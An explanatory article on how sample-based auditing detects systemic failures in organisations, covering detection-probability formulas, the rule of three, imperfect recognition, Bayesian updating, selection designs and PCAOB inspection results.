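# How sample-based auditing can detect systemic failures in large organisations

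## What a sample audit is and what makes a failure systemic

An audit is an independent examination of an organisation's work or records against the requirements of a law, contract or standard. In a sample audit, the auditor examines only some of the organisation's projects and uses them to judge the whole. Accountants check company books this way, government audit offices check public programmes, and certification bodies check factories and laboratories. A sample audit can miss a failure because the auditor may not examine the projects where something went wrong, or may examine one of them and overlook the fault.

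### Why auditors sample

Large organisations have more projects than anyone can afford to check. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the firms that audit companies listed in the United States, weighs the cost and time of examining everything against the harm that could follow from a wrong decision. Auditors have to examine everything when that harm is too great to risk, which the PCAOB thinks is seldom the case. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2025), the draft of a standard that the International Organization for Standardization published in final form in 2026, justifies sampling on the grounds that an audit has limited time and resources.

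Medical billing is a typical case. Sampling lets the government estimate overpayments when the claims are too many or too complex to review one by one, according to the *MFCU Sampling Guidance* from the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services.

Sometimes a full check is feasible. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tells its staff in *Using Probability, Nonprobability, and Certainty Samples* (2009) to consider one when the population is small, when the data are cheap to obtain and analyse, or when the answer has to be very precise. The GAO's stock example is a survey of all 50 states. A full check removes sampling error, which affects even a well-designed sample because a sample only approximates the whole, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Conducting Surveys*. Auditors also combine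 the two approaches. Under AS 2315, an auditor examines every item for which sampling would be too risky, such as one so large that a mistake in it alone could distort the accounts, and samples from the rest.

### What an audit may be for

Many audits aim to estimate how common or how costly a failure is. The GAO's examples are the percentage of an agency's officials who received certain training and the total dollar value of erroneous transactions in an agency's system. In a PCAOB example, an auditor checks a sample of 50 items out of 1,000, finds $3,000 of overstatement and projects an overstatement of $60,000 for all 1,000.

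Other audits need only one case. If an auditor finds forged safety certificates in a single project, the auditor can say that the organisation's controls let forgeries through, however many others there are. GAO's *Statistical Sampling*, a manual for its auditors, has a separate part on discovery sampling, the technique for finding such a case. The GAO also accepts that a few hand-picked cases can establish vulnerability to fraud, although auditors can't estimate from them how much fraud there is.

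An audit may also act as a deterrent. This effect is largely on projects that the auditor never examines, because their managers did not know beforehand that they would be skipped. The PCAOB reviews only portions of an accounting firm's work and describes its aim as the "prevention, detection, and deterrence" of deficiencies. Deterrence depends on the audited organisation having no control over which projects are chosen. In its account of its 2026 inspection procedures, the PCAOB states that the inspected firm has no opportunity to limit or influence the selection.

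### Projects, audit lists and ways of choosing

A project is the unit that an audit examines, such as a contract, a building site, a grant, a bank account or, in a company that trains AI models, a training run. The audit list is the list of projects from which the auditor draws the sample. Statisticians call it the sampling frame.

The list an auditor samples from is easy to confuse with the organisation itself. The main international rules on audit sampling are in ISA 530, a standard of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Its newest national version, *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 530, Audit Sampling* (2026), from New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB), uses "population" for both the data the auditor selects from and the data the auditor wants to draw a conclusion about. These are the same only if nothing is missing from the list, so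 the auditor has to obtain evidence that the population is complete. As the PCAOB explains, an auditor who samples recorded purchases cannot find the purchases that nobody recorded. To find those, the auditor has to start from a source that would include them, such as later payments to suppliers.

Random selection means choosing projects by chance, with known probabilities. Risk-based selection means choosing the projects that look most likely to be failing. According to the GAO, an auditor can generalise only from a sample in which every unit had a known chance of selection, and picking at random does not by itself make a sample suitable for this. For example, an audit team may pick a few sites at random only to avoid the appearance of bias. In ordinary speech, both random and risk-based selections are samples, but the XRB's definition of audit sampling requires that every item have a chance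 of selection, which rules out a choice confined to suspicious projects. GAO's *Selecting a Sample of Nongeneralizable Cases* (2014) notes that financial auditors call such choices "selections".

The PCAOB's yearly inspection of the accounting firm Ernst & Young combines risk-based and random selection. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026) covers 64 of the firm's audits of companies. Inspectors chose 48 for their risk and 12 at random, and a team that studies current risks and emerging topics reviewed the other 4. Inspectors found 3 audits in which the firm lacked sufficient evidence for its opinion, all from the risk-based group. Risk-based choices accounted for 17 of 18 such cases the year before and 19 of 22 the year before that. These choices help inspectors find bad audits, but they cannot be used to estimate what share of Ernst & Young's audits are bad. The PCAOB warns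 that its selection is not a representative sample of the firm's work. The random choices are meant to make it harder for the firm to predict which audits will be inspected.

### Isolated and systemic failures

An imaginary organisation has 400 projects, 20 in each of 20 departments. Twenty of the projects are failing, meaning that they contain fraud or serious error. An outside auditor has the time and money to examine 30 projects and does not know how many are failing or where they are. There might be one failing project in each department, or all 20 might be in the same department.

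A systemic failure is fraud or error that occurs in many projects because of a shared cause, such as a policy, an incentive, a tool or a manager. If head office pays bonuses for finishing on time and project managers across the organisation skip inspections to earn them, the failure is systemic, even though each manager decided alone. An isolated failure occurs in one project and has a cause that other projects do not share, as when a site manager pockets the petty cash.

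An auditor cannot tell from the number of failing projects alone whether the failures share a cause. The organisation's 20 bad projects could be unrelated blunders, or they could all result from one department head telling every manager in the department to backdate invoices. Unrelated blunders can be corrected one at a time, but if the failures share a cause, correcting only the projects the auditor happened to see leaves that cause in place, and more failures will follow.

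ISA 530 requires the auditor to investigate the nature and cause of every error in the sample. If many errors share a feature, such as a location, a product line or a period of time, the auditor may examine every item in the population with that feature. The XRB adds that such errors may be intentional and point to fraud. The PCAOB lists fraud, carelessness and misunderstanding of instructions among the possible causes of errors. Carelessness is often limited to one person, so it is less likely to be systemic than a badly written instruction, which affects everyone who follows it.

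An auditor may also conclude that an error is an anomaly, which ISA 530 defines as one that is "demonstrably not representative" of errors in the population. The XRB expects this to happen only in extremely rare circumstances, and the auditor must do extra work to become highly certain that the error does not affect the remaining items. Auditors therefore start by presuming that an error in the sample represents others outside it, but this does not make the error systemic. Clerks in every department may occasionally mistype figures for no common reason, and an auditor who projects their errors to the whole organisation will get the total right without having found a shared cause.

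In its reports, the PCAOB separates deficiencies in individual audits from defects in a firm's system of quality control, which is meant to keep all the firm's audits up to standard. Inspectors first record the deficiencies, then judge whether they indicate a defect in the system by considering their nature, significance and frequency, the firm's methods and guidance, and possible root causes. The PCAOB warns readers against inferring such a defect from any number of deficient audits. Outsiders usually don't learn of these defects, because the law keeps criticism of a firm's quality control out of the public report unless the firm fails to address it within 12 months. The European Union's rules for auditing its funds go further and treat systemic errors as a separate category.

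### Sampling risk and non-sampling risk

ISA 530 distinguishes two risks that can lead an auditor to a wrong conclusion. Sampling risk is the risk that the auditor's conclusion from a sample differs from the one the same procedure would have produced if applied to everything. Non-sampling risk is the risk of a wrong conclusion for any other reason. AUASB's *ASA 530 Audit Sampling* (2009), the Australian version, uses the same definitions. In August the IAASB (2026) proposed revising three related standards, including the one on audit evidence, but not ISA 530, so the definitions are likely to stand for some time.

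Suppose that the auditor of the imaginary organisation draws 30 projects at random, examines each one correctly, and happens to draw none of the 20 that are failing. The auditor concludes that all is well. The same work on all 400 projects would have led to the opposite conclusion, so this is sampling risk. Now suppose that one of the 30 is failing, but the auditor accepts inspection records that its manager forged. The draw did not cause this mistake, so it is an example of non-sampling risk. The XRB's own examples are using an unsuitable procedure, misreading evidence and failing to recognise an error.

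An unlucky sample can also make a sound organisation look bad. Auditors worry less about this kind of sampling risk because a false alarm usually leads to more work, which tends to expose the mistake, whereas a false all-clear normally ends the inquiry.

A larger sample reduces sampling risk by an amount statisticians can calculate, but it does not reduce non-sampling risk, such as the risk that an auditor mistakes a forged record for a real one. The PCAOB notes that an auditor may apply a procedure to every transaction and still fail to detect a material misstatement. It also holds, in the version of AS 2315 that applies until 15 December 2026, that good planning and supervision can reduce non-sampling risk to a negligible level. That seems optimistic for fraud, where the people who prepare the records are trying to defeat the procedure.

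Non-sampling risk is also much harder to measure, as a dispute over the PCAOB's own results shows. The share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies at the four largest accounting firms fell from 26% in the 2023 inspections to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), a commentary on a Columbia Law School site, puts the odds that chance produced the latest fall at 1 in 14,000. An AI model did the calculation and the commentator checked it. The calculation assumes that audits are selected for inspection at random, but most of Ernst & Young's were selected by risk, so the figure is less reliable than its precision suggests. The PCAOB also cautions that the mix of audits it inspects changes from year to year. Still, chance alone is a poor explanation for a drop of that size. Better auditing could explain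 it, and so could a more lenient regulator. The commentator suspects that the PCAOB's board or the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees it, removed findings that inspectors had proposed, but he admits that this piles one speculation on another, since the process is confidential.

### Five conditions for detection

That suspicion concerns a stage that ISA 530's two risks do not quite cover. Both risks describe how an auditor reaches a wrong conclusion, but an auditor can reach the right conclusion without anyone outside ever hearing of it. An audit can bring a systemic failure to light only if five things happen in order.

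1. The failing project is on the audit list. If the organisation leaves it off, by oversight or on purpose, no method of selection can reach it.
2. The auditor selects it. Sampling risk belongs to this step, and this is the only step at which a larger sample helps directly.
3. The auditor recognises the failure. The recognition rate is the chance that an auditor who examines a failing project sees that it is failing. It depends on the auditor's skill and also on access limits, meaning any rule or practice that keeps projects, records, people or time from the auditor.
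4. The auditor reports the failure. An auditor who depends on the organisation for future work may have reason to soften a finding, and others may strike it out before publication.
5. Someone shows that its cause is shared. The auditor may do this, or a regulator, an internal investigator or a court may do it later with evidence that the auditor never had.

Detection probability is the chance that an audit finds at least one failing project, given that some exist. It depends on whether the list includes failing projects, whether the sample includes any of them, and whether the auditor recognises them as failing. A clean audit is one that finds no failing project in its sample. In the imaginary organisation, an audit could be clean because the auditor happened to draw 30 sound projects, because the list omitted the 20 failing ones, or because the auditor examined several of the 20 and believed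 the paperwork, and the report would read the same in each case.

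## How the chance of detection depends on sample size

Selection is the only one of the five conditions whose probability an auditor can calculate exactly. The calculation assumes that the audit list is complete, that the auditor selects projects at random, and that the auditor recognises every failing project in the sample. The last assumption is hard to believe when someone is hiding the failure, and dropping it changes the results considerably.

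### The detection formulas

An organisation with a very large number of projects is the simplest case, because examining a few of them hardly changes the mix of those that remain. If a share p of the projects is failing, a project chosen at random is sound with probability 1 − p. An audit is clean only if every project in the sample is sound. For n projects the chance of that is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)^n. In all other cases the auditor finds at least one failing project, so:

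detection probability = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 5% of cases are failures, the chance that a sample of 30 contains none is 0.95^30, or about 21.5%, so the chance of detecting at least one is about 78.5%.

The imaginary organisation has only 400 projects, and its auditor never examines the same one twice. Every sound project that the auditor sets aside leaves fewer sound ones, so the chance of hitting a failing one rises slightly with each draw. If 20 of the 400 are failing, the first project is sound with probability 380/400, the second with probability 379/399, and the thirtieth with probability 351/371. Multiplying all thirty fractions gives 20.2%, so the auditor has a 79.8% chance of finding at least one of the 20. For N projects of which D are failing, the general formula is:

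detection probability = 1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the number of samples that contain only sound projects, divided by the number of all possible samples. It comes from the hypergeometric distribution.

If only one of the 400 projects is failing, the chance that it is among the 30 the auditor samples is 30/400, or 7.5%. The same audit is therefore fairly likely to find a failure that affects one project in twenty, but unlikely to find a single failing project. The table shows the chance of finding at least one failing project in an organisation of 400 projects, for several sample sizes.

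| Projects examined | 1 failing (0.25%) | 4 failing (1%) | 20 failing (5%) | 40 failing (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5% | 10% | 40% | 66% |
| 30 | 7.5% | 27% | 80% | 96% |
| 60 | 15% | 48% | 96% | over 99% |
| 120 | 30% | 76% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 200 | 50% | 94% | over 99% | over 99% |

When 20 projects are failing, examining 30 projects instead of 10 doubles the chance of detection, but examining 120 instead of 60 adds less than four percentage points. When only one project is failing, each additional project the auditor examines adds the same quarter of a percentage point.

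An auditor who does not know how many projects an organisation has can use the formula for a very large organisation, which errs towards a larger sample. *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens*, a report on disease surveillance in the European Union, gives this advice for animal populations of unknown size. In one of its examples, this formula leads to 332 samples and the exact formula to 313.

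### When the number examined matters and when the share does

The chance that an audit detects a common failure depends much more on the number of projects sampled than on the share covered, though people often judge audits by that share. If 5% of projects are failing, a random sample of 30 has a 79.8% chance of including at least one of them in an organisation with 400 projects and a 78.7% chance in an organisation with 4,000, although the share examined drops from 7.5% to 0.75%. Rivest (2006), in *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit*, compares this to looking for black grains in well-mixed white sand, where a handful is enough whether it comes from a cup or a beach.

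When only a few projects are failing and their number does not grow with the organisation, the chance of detection depends mainly on the share of projects examined. If one project in 4,000 is failing, a sample of 30 has a 0.75% chance of including it, and raising that chance to 7.5% would take a sample of 300. Aslam, Popa and Rivest (2007), in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, point out that the chance of a miss stays the same if the number of failing projects and the number of examined projects are swapped. The failing projects can therefore be treated as the random sample and the examined ones as the targets. Each failing project is then missed with probability 1 − n/N, where n/N is the share examined, and all D of them are missed with a probability of roughly (1 − n/N)^D. An auditor who examines 10% of projects will miss all of 4 failing ones about two times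 in three, in a large organisation of any size.

Legislators have tended to set audit sizes as percentages. McCarthy, Stanislevic and colleagues (2007), in *Percentage-based versus SAFE Vote Tabulation Auditing*, examined American proposals to recount between 2% and 10% of voting precincts by hand after an election and compare the results with the machine totals. If machines have miscounted 8% of precincts, a sample of 60 has at least a 99% chance of including one of them, however many precincts there are. A 10% audit is too weak in small districts. In a district of 100 precincts, it covers only 10 and has less than a 60% chance of finding a miscount. In large districts it is wasteful, because in a district of 1,000 precincts it covers 100 and does little better than the sample of 60. Rivest calculates that a 1% audit gives a 95% chance of detection only if at least 300 precincts have been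 miscounted.

### Deciding how much failure an audit should be able to find

Before choosing a sample size, an auditor has to decide how common failing projects must be for the audit to detect them. Epidemiologists who test herds for disease call this figure the design prevalence. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* recommends reporting a negative result as, say, 95% confidence that the disease's prevalence is below the design prevalence, which is a weaker claim than saying the herd is free of disease.

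In elections the margin of victory supplies the figure. Rivest takes a county of 400 precincts that the apparent winner carried by 1% of the vote. He assumes that nobody would dare to shift more than 20% of the votes in any precinct, because a bigger shift would attract attention. At least 10 precincts would then have to be wrong to change the result, and an auditor needs to examine 103 to have a 95% chance of finding one. Aslam and colleagues offer a formula that election officials can work out on a pocket calculator. For a chance c of finding at least one of D failing projects among N, the sample size is:

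n = (N − (D − 1)/2) × (1 − (1 − c)^(1/D)), rounded up

They prove that the formula never gives too small a sample, and in their tests it was never more than one too large. For the imaginary organisation with 20 failing projects and c at 95%, it gives 55, nearly twice the 30 the auditor can check. The required sample grows steeply as failures become rarer. Among 500 precincts, the auditor needs 14 if 100 are bad, 69 if 20 are bad, and 475 if only one is.

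Few organisations have anything as clear as a winning margin to set how much error an audit must be able to detect. Counting every project equally is also a problem, because some are much larger than others. McCarthy and colleagues found that in Ohio's Fifth Congressional District in 2004, the 55 largest of 640 precincts held 15% of the votes. Tampering with those 55 could do as much harm as tampering with 96 average ones, and a random sample of precincts would be less likely to catch it. For a district of 500 precincts and a 5-point margin, they estimate that a similar spread of sizes lowers a 3% audit's chance of detection from about 87% to about 66%. Fraud hidden in a few big contracts is harder to detect for the same reason, so the auditor should plan for the lower figure.

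### The rule of three

Most auditors face the reverse problem. They have found no failures and want to know how common failures could still be. By the rule of three, after n clean results the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 30 clean projects, it is below about 10%.

The rule follows from the first formula. If the failure rate is p, the probability of n clean results is (1 − p)^n. An auditor can rule out any rate that would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time, so the highest rate the auditor cannot rule out satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so n × p is close to 3.

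The epidemiologists James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained the rule of three to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). In their example, a dye that radiologists inject into patients causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000. A report on the first 167 patients given a new dye lists no reactions. By the rule of three, the new dye's risk could still be as high as 1.8%, twelve times that of the old dye, so the report doesn't show whether the new dye is safer or much more dangerous. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) use the same example in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who report complication rates of zero, but only for series of more than 30 patients.

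In smaller samples the rule overstates the limit somewhat. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, Richard Browne suggests 3/(n + 1.7) instead, which stays within about 1% of the exact value for samples as small as 3. For 30 clean projects, his formula gives 9.5%. An exact calculation for an organisation with 400 projects gives nearly the same answer: with 95% confidence, the auditor can rule out 37 or more failing projects, but not 36. The result would therefore be easily consistent with 20 failing projects.

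The rule assumes that each project in the sample had the same chance of failing, independently of the others. Random selection from a large, complete list comes close to meeting this assumption, but a sample of 30 projects offered by the organisation does not. The rule also assumes that the auditor would have recognised any failure in the sample.

Limits for separate samples can't simply be carried over to the whole company. Suppose that an audit samples 30 projects in each of ten equally large divisions and finds no failures. Each division then has a limit of 10%, but the 300 clean results together give the company a limit of about 1%. A company-wide failure rate of 10% isn't plausible, because all ten samples would have to miss the failures by chance. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule because combining such limits compounds the pessimism beyond the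 5% people had in mind.

### Adding the recognition rate

The formulas so far assume a recognition rate of 100%. If the rate is r, a project drawn at random from a very large organisation leads to a finding only if it is failing and the auditor recognises the failure, which has a probability of r × p. The detection probability becomes 1 − (1 − r × p)^n. *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection by combining transmission model predictions* uses the same adjustment for medical tests that miss some infections, with the test's sensitivity in place of r. Its formula also allows for false positives, which auditors can usually ignore because they investigate an apparent fault before reporting it.

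For a finite organisation, the auditor has to add up the chance of a miss for each number of failing projects the sample could contain. *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the "clean trade"* sets out this method, which the epidemiologists Cameron and Baldock devised for screening animals. In the imaginary organisation, a sample of 30 contains none of the 20 failing projects 20.2% of the time, exactly one 34.5% of the time, exactly two 27.0% of the time, and so on. At a recognition rate of 60%, the auditor misses one failing project with probability 0.4, both of two with probability 0.16 and all of three with probability 0.064. Weighting each case by how often it occurs gives a 39% chance of a clean audit, so imperfect recognition lowers the detection probability from about 80% to about 61%. If only one project in the organisation is failing, the detection probability drops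 from 7.5% to 4.5%.

The rule of three gives a weaker bound when auditors miss some failures. If they recognise only 60% of the failures in the projects they examine, a sample of 30 projects is equivalent to 18 examined perfectly. A clean audit then rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 17%, compared with 10% if auditors recognised every failure.

These figures assume that missing one failing project does not make the auditor more likely to miss the next. That is reasonable if the auditor misses things through haste, but less so if all 20 managers use the same forged certificate and the auditor cannot tell it from a real one. If there is a 60% chance that the auditor can recognise the forgery, the detection probability is 0.6 × 79.8%, or 48%. Sampling more projects could raise it to at most 60%, even if the auditor checked all 400. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based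 methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* similarly concludes that proving a population free of infection would take a perfect test on every individual. Systemic failures share a cause and may well be hidden in the same way, so the lower figure of 48% is often more realistic.

### How far a clean audit should change a forecast

An auditor with an 80% chance of detecting the 20 failing projects may say after a clean audit that there is "80% confidence" that the organisation does not have them. The 80% is how often the method would catch the failure if it were there, and it does not depend on how likely the failure was before the audit. It is easy to mistake for the probability that the organisation is free of the failure. *Monitoring Pathogens in Free-Living Large Herbivores in a Nature Reserve*, a study of grazing animals in the Netherlands, uses the heading "Probability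 of Freedom From Infection" for a confidence calculation of this kind.

Getting to a probability takes a prior, which is an estimate made before the audit of how likely the failure is. Suppose that someone who knows the industry thinks there is a 20% chance that the organisation has a systemic failure in 20 of its 400 projects, and an 80% chance that it has no failing projects at all. In 1,000 organisations like this, 200 would have the failure. An auditor who examines 30 projects at a recognition rate of 60% would find nothing in about 79 of those 200. The audits of the 800 sound ones would all be clean. Of the 879 clean audits, then, 79 would be wrong, and the probability of a systemic failure after a clean audit is 79/879, or about 9%. Bayes' rule puts this in general form:

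P(failure | clean) = P(failure) × P(clean | failure) / [P(failure) × P(clean | failure) + P(no failure)]

The audit roughly halved the estimated risk, which is useful, but the remaining risk is substantial. With a perfect recognition rate, the estimate would have fallen to 4.8%. If the forecaster had been worried about one rogue project instead of 20, the same clean audit would have lowered the estimate only from 20% to 19.3%.

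The prior matters as much as the audit. If the forecaster had started at 50%, a clean audit would have lowered the estimate to 28%. Starting from 90%, a clean audit would have left it at 65% even if the auditor never missed a failure in the sample, and the "80% confidence" would be unchanged. To avoid relying on personal judgement, people sometimes use a prior that is meant to be neutral. Winkler and colleagues show that this doesn't work when no failures are observed, because the usual neutral priors give different answers. With ten clean observations, the upper limit on the failure rate ranges from almost nothing to 24%, depending on which prior the analyst picks. These priors also put half their weight on failure rates above 50%, which hardly anyone would consider realistic for a dye or a company.

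Winkler and colleagues prefer a prior based on what people already know. For the new dye they start from the old one's record, and after 167 patients without a reaction their upper limit is 0.11%, against 1.8% by the rule of three. Almost all of the difference comes from assuming that the new dye is probably about as safe as the old one. An organisation wanting to look good could make a similar assumption about itself, so anyone relying on an audit should ask who supplied the prior and on what evidence. *Bayesian Tabulation Audits* (2018) applies this method to elections. After each new batch of ballots, the auditor recalculates the probability that the reported winner really won. The prior is stated explicitly, so others can challenge it.

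Deliberately pessimistic assumptions can also make a risk look smaller. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme that had produced about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three put the false positive rate at up to 0.023%, and at that rate she had a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, compared with 5.3% at the best estimate of the rate. The cautious figure made the illness look less likely because it made a false alarm look more likely. Similarly, a forecaster who assumes the worst in auditing, supposing that any systemic failure would affect 40 projects instead of 20, will expect an audit to find it more easily. A clean audit then appears to lower the risk from 20% to 3.6% instead of to 9%.

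### Repeated audits

One audit of 30 projects has a 39% chance of missing all 20 failing ones, at a recognition rate of 60%. If the auditor draws a new random sample each year, the chance of missing them every time falls to 15% after two years, 6% after three and less than 1% after five. If the audits find nothing, the forecast falls from 20% to 9% after the first, 3.7% after the second and 1.5% after the third. This is a strong result for a modest yearly budget, and it may be the best argument for auditing the same organisation regularly.

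Multiplying the chances of a miss in successive audits is correct only if each is the chance of a miss given that the earlier audits also missed. Aslam and colleagues account for this in a plan where officials check one precinct in every county and then draw a random sample from the rest. They calculate the second stage by assuming that all the bad precincts are still among those that remain. If auditors draw a new sample from the full list every year, the samples are independent and the chance of selecting a given project is the same each time. An auditor who skips projects already examined does slightly better, as long as the projects stay the same. After three years, the chance of having examined a single failing project is 22.5% instead of 20.9%. The drawback is that managers whose projects have been examined know they will be skipped.

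Independence is much more doubtful for recognition, because the same firm using the same checklist tends to overlook the same things. If there is a 40% chance that the auditor's methods cannot reveal this kind of fraud, three years of audits have just under a 60% chance of finding it, compared with 94% if the auditor had an independent chance of recognising it in each failing project sampled. The forecast probability of fraud would drop from 20% to 11.5% after the first clean audit, and further clean audits would never bring it below 9%. Changing the auditor or the method would then help more than repeating the same audit for another year.

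The calculation also assumes that the failure was there from the start. An audit from two years ago could not have detected a failure caused by a bonus scheme introduced last spring. If a new systemic failure of this size has a 5% chance of starting in any year, the probability that one is present does not fall towards zero over a run of clean audits. If auditors have an independent chance of recognising the failure at each failing project, this probability levels off at about 3.4% just after each clean audit and rises to about 8.2% by the next audit.

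## How the choice of projects changes what an audit finds

If an auditor picks 30 of the imaginary organisation's 400 projects by simple random selection, where every possible set of 30 is equally likely, the auditor has an 80% chance of catching at least one of the 20 failing projects. Other ways of choosing 30 projects can raise the chance to 100% or cut it to 15%, depending on where the failing projects are. The comparisons below assume that the auditor recognises every failing project in the sample.

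### Simple random, stratified and clustered selection

For a simple random selection, the auditor numbers the projects from 1 to 400 and has a computer draw 30 different numbers. The auditor needs a complete list but no other knowledge of the projects, and can use the results to estimate the failure rate of the whole organisation. But a department with 20 projects has a 20% chance of not appearing in the sample, so on average the auditor sees nothing from 4 of the 20 departments.

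In stratified selection, the auditor divides the list of projects into groups, called strata, and draws at random within each group. With a sample of 30 projects, the auditor could take one from every department and a second from ten departments chosen at random. This covers every department, but the auditor can learn little about a department from one project.

In clustered selection, the auditor picks a few groups at random and examines several projects in each. For example, examining ten projects in each of three departments gives a sample of 30. Auditors do this to save money, since visiting three sites costs less than visiting 20 and they have to learn only three filing systems.

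The table compares the chance of finding at least one failing project for different arrangements of the 20.

| Where the 20 failing projects are | Simple random | One or two from every department | Ten from each of three departments |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in one department | 80% | 100% | 15% |
| Five in each of four departments | 80% | 82% | 50% |
| One in each department | 80% | 79% | 88% |

Suppose every project in one of an organisation's 20 departments is failing, and no project elsewhere is. An auditor who visits three departments at random has a 3 in 20 chance of visiting the failing one, and examining more projects in those three would not raise that chance. An auditor who examines at least one project from every department is certain to examine a failing one.

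Under all three methods, every project has a 7.5% chance of selection, and the auditor finds 1.5 failing projects on average. With clustered selection, the auditor usually finds none and occasionally finds ten. When each department has one failing project, clustering does slightly better than the alternatives, because the auditor examines half of each department visited and so has a 50% chance of finding its failing project.

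Stratified selection also lets an auditor sample some groups more heavily and still estimate a rate for the whole organisation. Suppose the auditor checks 10 of the 20 projects in a suspicious department and 20 of the 380 elsewhere, and finds 5 failing in the department and 1 elsewhere. Six out of 30 is 20%, but that figure gives the department far too much weight. Scaling each group up to its full size gives 10 failing projects in the department and 19 elsewhere, which is 29 out of 400, or about 7%.

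### The design effect

Survey statisticians measure the cost of clustering with the design effect. It is the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an estimate, compared with a simple random sample of the same size:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of projects examined in each cluster, and ρ (rho) measures how alike the projects in a cluster are. If the auditor can learn nothing about a department's other projects from a failure in one, ρ is 0 and clustering does not make the estimate less precise. If in each department either every project is failing or none is, ρ is 1.

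With ten projects from each department and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1, or 1.9. Dividing 30 by 1.9 gives about 16, so the 30 projects give an estimate as precise as 16 drawn at random would. When ρ is 1, as in the top row of the table, the design effect is 10 and the 30 projects give only the precision of 3. After the first project in each department, the other nine add no information.

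Visiting more departments recovers most of the loss. If ρ is 0.1, three projects from each of ten departments have a design effect of 1.2, so the sample is as precise as 25 projects chosen at random. If one department has all the failures, the chance of finding a failure rises from 15% to 50%.

The auditor does not know ρ beforehand, but earlier audits and the suspected cause of the failures may give an idea of it. If a department head tells managers to backdate invoices, the failures cluster in that department, whereas a bonus scheme run from head office can cause failures anywhere. An auditor who suspects corrupt local managers should therefore be more reluctant to save on travel than one who suspects head office.

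### Money-weighted selection

All the methods so far treat a project worth $50,000 like one worth $5 million. Money-weighted selection, which accountants call monetary-unit or dollar-unit sampling, instead gives every dollar the same chance of selection. The auditor draws dollars at random from the total. *Audits of Grant or Contribution Programs*, a guide for auditors from the Office of the Auditor General of Canada, explains that selecting a dollar brings the whole project file into the sample, so large projects come up more often.

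Suppose the 400 projects cost $100 million in total, and the auditor picks 30 of those dollars at random and audits the projects they were spent on. A $2 million project has a 45% chance of selection and a $50,000 project a 1.5% chance. If the 20 failing projects cost $20 million in total, the auditor is over 99% likely to catch at least one. If they cost $1 million in total, the chance falls to 26%, compared with 80% under simple random selection.

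Money-weighted selection is therefore a good way to find out how much money is at stake. The Canadian guide recommends it for that purpose. To find out how common a fault is, the guide recommends attribute sampling, which gives every project the same chance of selection. But cost can be a poor measure of harm, because a forged safety certificate on a cheap repair can kill people.

### Risk-based selection

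In a risk-based selection, the auditor ranks projects by how likely they are to be failing and examines the ones near the top. The ranking may come from a formula, complaints or experience. Suppose the imaginary organisation's auditor has a scoring formula that flags 40 projects, including 10 of the 20 failing ones. If the auditor examines 30 of the 40, they will find 7.5 failing projects on average, five times as many as in a random sample of 30.

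The auditor still can't say how common failure is. A quarter of the projects in the sample are failing, against 5% in the whole organisation. To correct the figure, the auditor would need to know the failure rate among the 360 projects that the formula did not flag, and has not examined any of them. The rule of three doesn't apply either if none of the flagged projects is failing. Those projects are evidence about the rest only if the unflagged projects are no more likely to be failing, which the formula was supposed to establish.

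Risk-based selection also misses failures that nobody anticipated. A formula built from past cases of inflated invoices may flag projects with large payments to new suppliers. If managers are now forging inspection records in projects that look ordinary, auditors who follow the formula will look elsewhere every year. Repeated random samples, by contrast, eventually reach every part of the project list. People who know roughly how the formula works can also keep their projects from being flagged, which is one reason auditors keep such formulas secret.

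The Canadian guide gives a limited role to projects that auditors choose deliberately. Auditors use them while planning, to find which parts of a grant programme deserve a full audit, and the guide warns against treating this stage as a search for faults to report. Auditors could in theory extend the testing until it met the standard for an audit, but the Office expects that this would usually be inefficient and take them down "many blind alleys". Auditors still normally rely on judgement for some other work, such as interviewing staff or reviewing the most valuable items.

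The guide requires a statistical sample for estimating what share of projects has a fault. According to the guide, a margin of 10 percentage points either way at 95% confidence is adequate for most audits. That takes 49 projects out of 100, 81 out of 500 and 96 out of 100,000. By the same calculation, the imaginary organisation would need 78. With only 30, the margin could be as wide as 17 points, so a sample that is quite good for finding a failure may be poor for measuring how common failures are.

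### How the PCAOB combines risk-based and random selection

In its 2025 inspections of Deloitte, KPMG and Ernst & Young, the PCAOB found 14 seriously deficient audits, all among those chosen for risk and none among the 36 chosen at random. According to the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) and *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026), inspectors selected 64 audits at each firm, including 48 for risk and 12 at random, as they did at Ernst & Young. They found 3 seriously deficient audits at Deloitte and 8 at KPMG, in addition to the 3 at Ernst & Young.

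This split is probably not due to chance. If the random selections had been as likely to be deficient as the risk-based ones, all 14 deficient cases would have landed in the risk-based group only about 4% of the time. Two years earlier, in the 2023 inspections of the three firms, the difference was smaller. That year, 30% of the risk-based selections were deficient (39 of 128), compared with 22% of the others (10 of 45), so inspectors' judgements of risk seem to have been only a modest guide to deficiencies.

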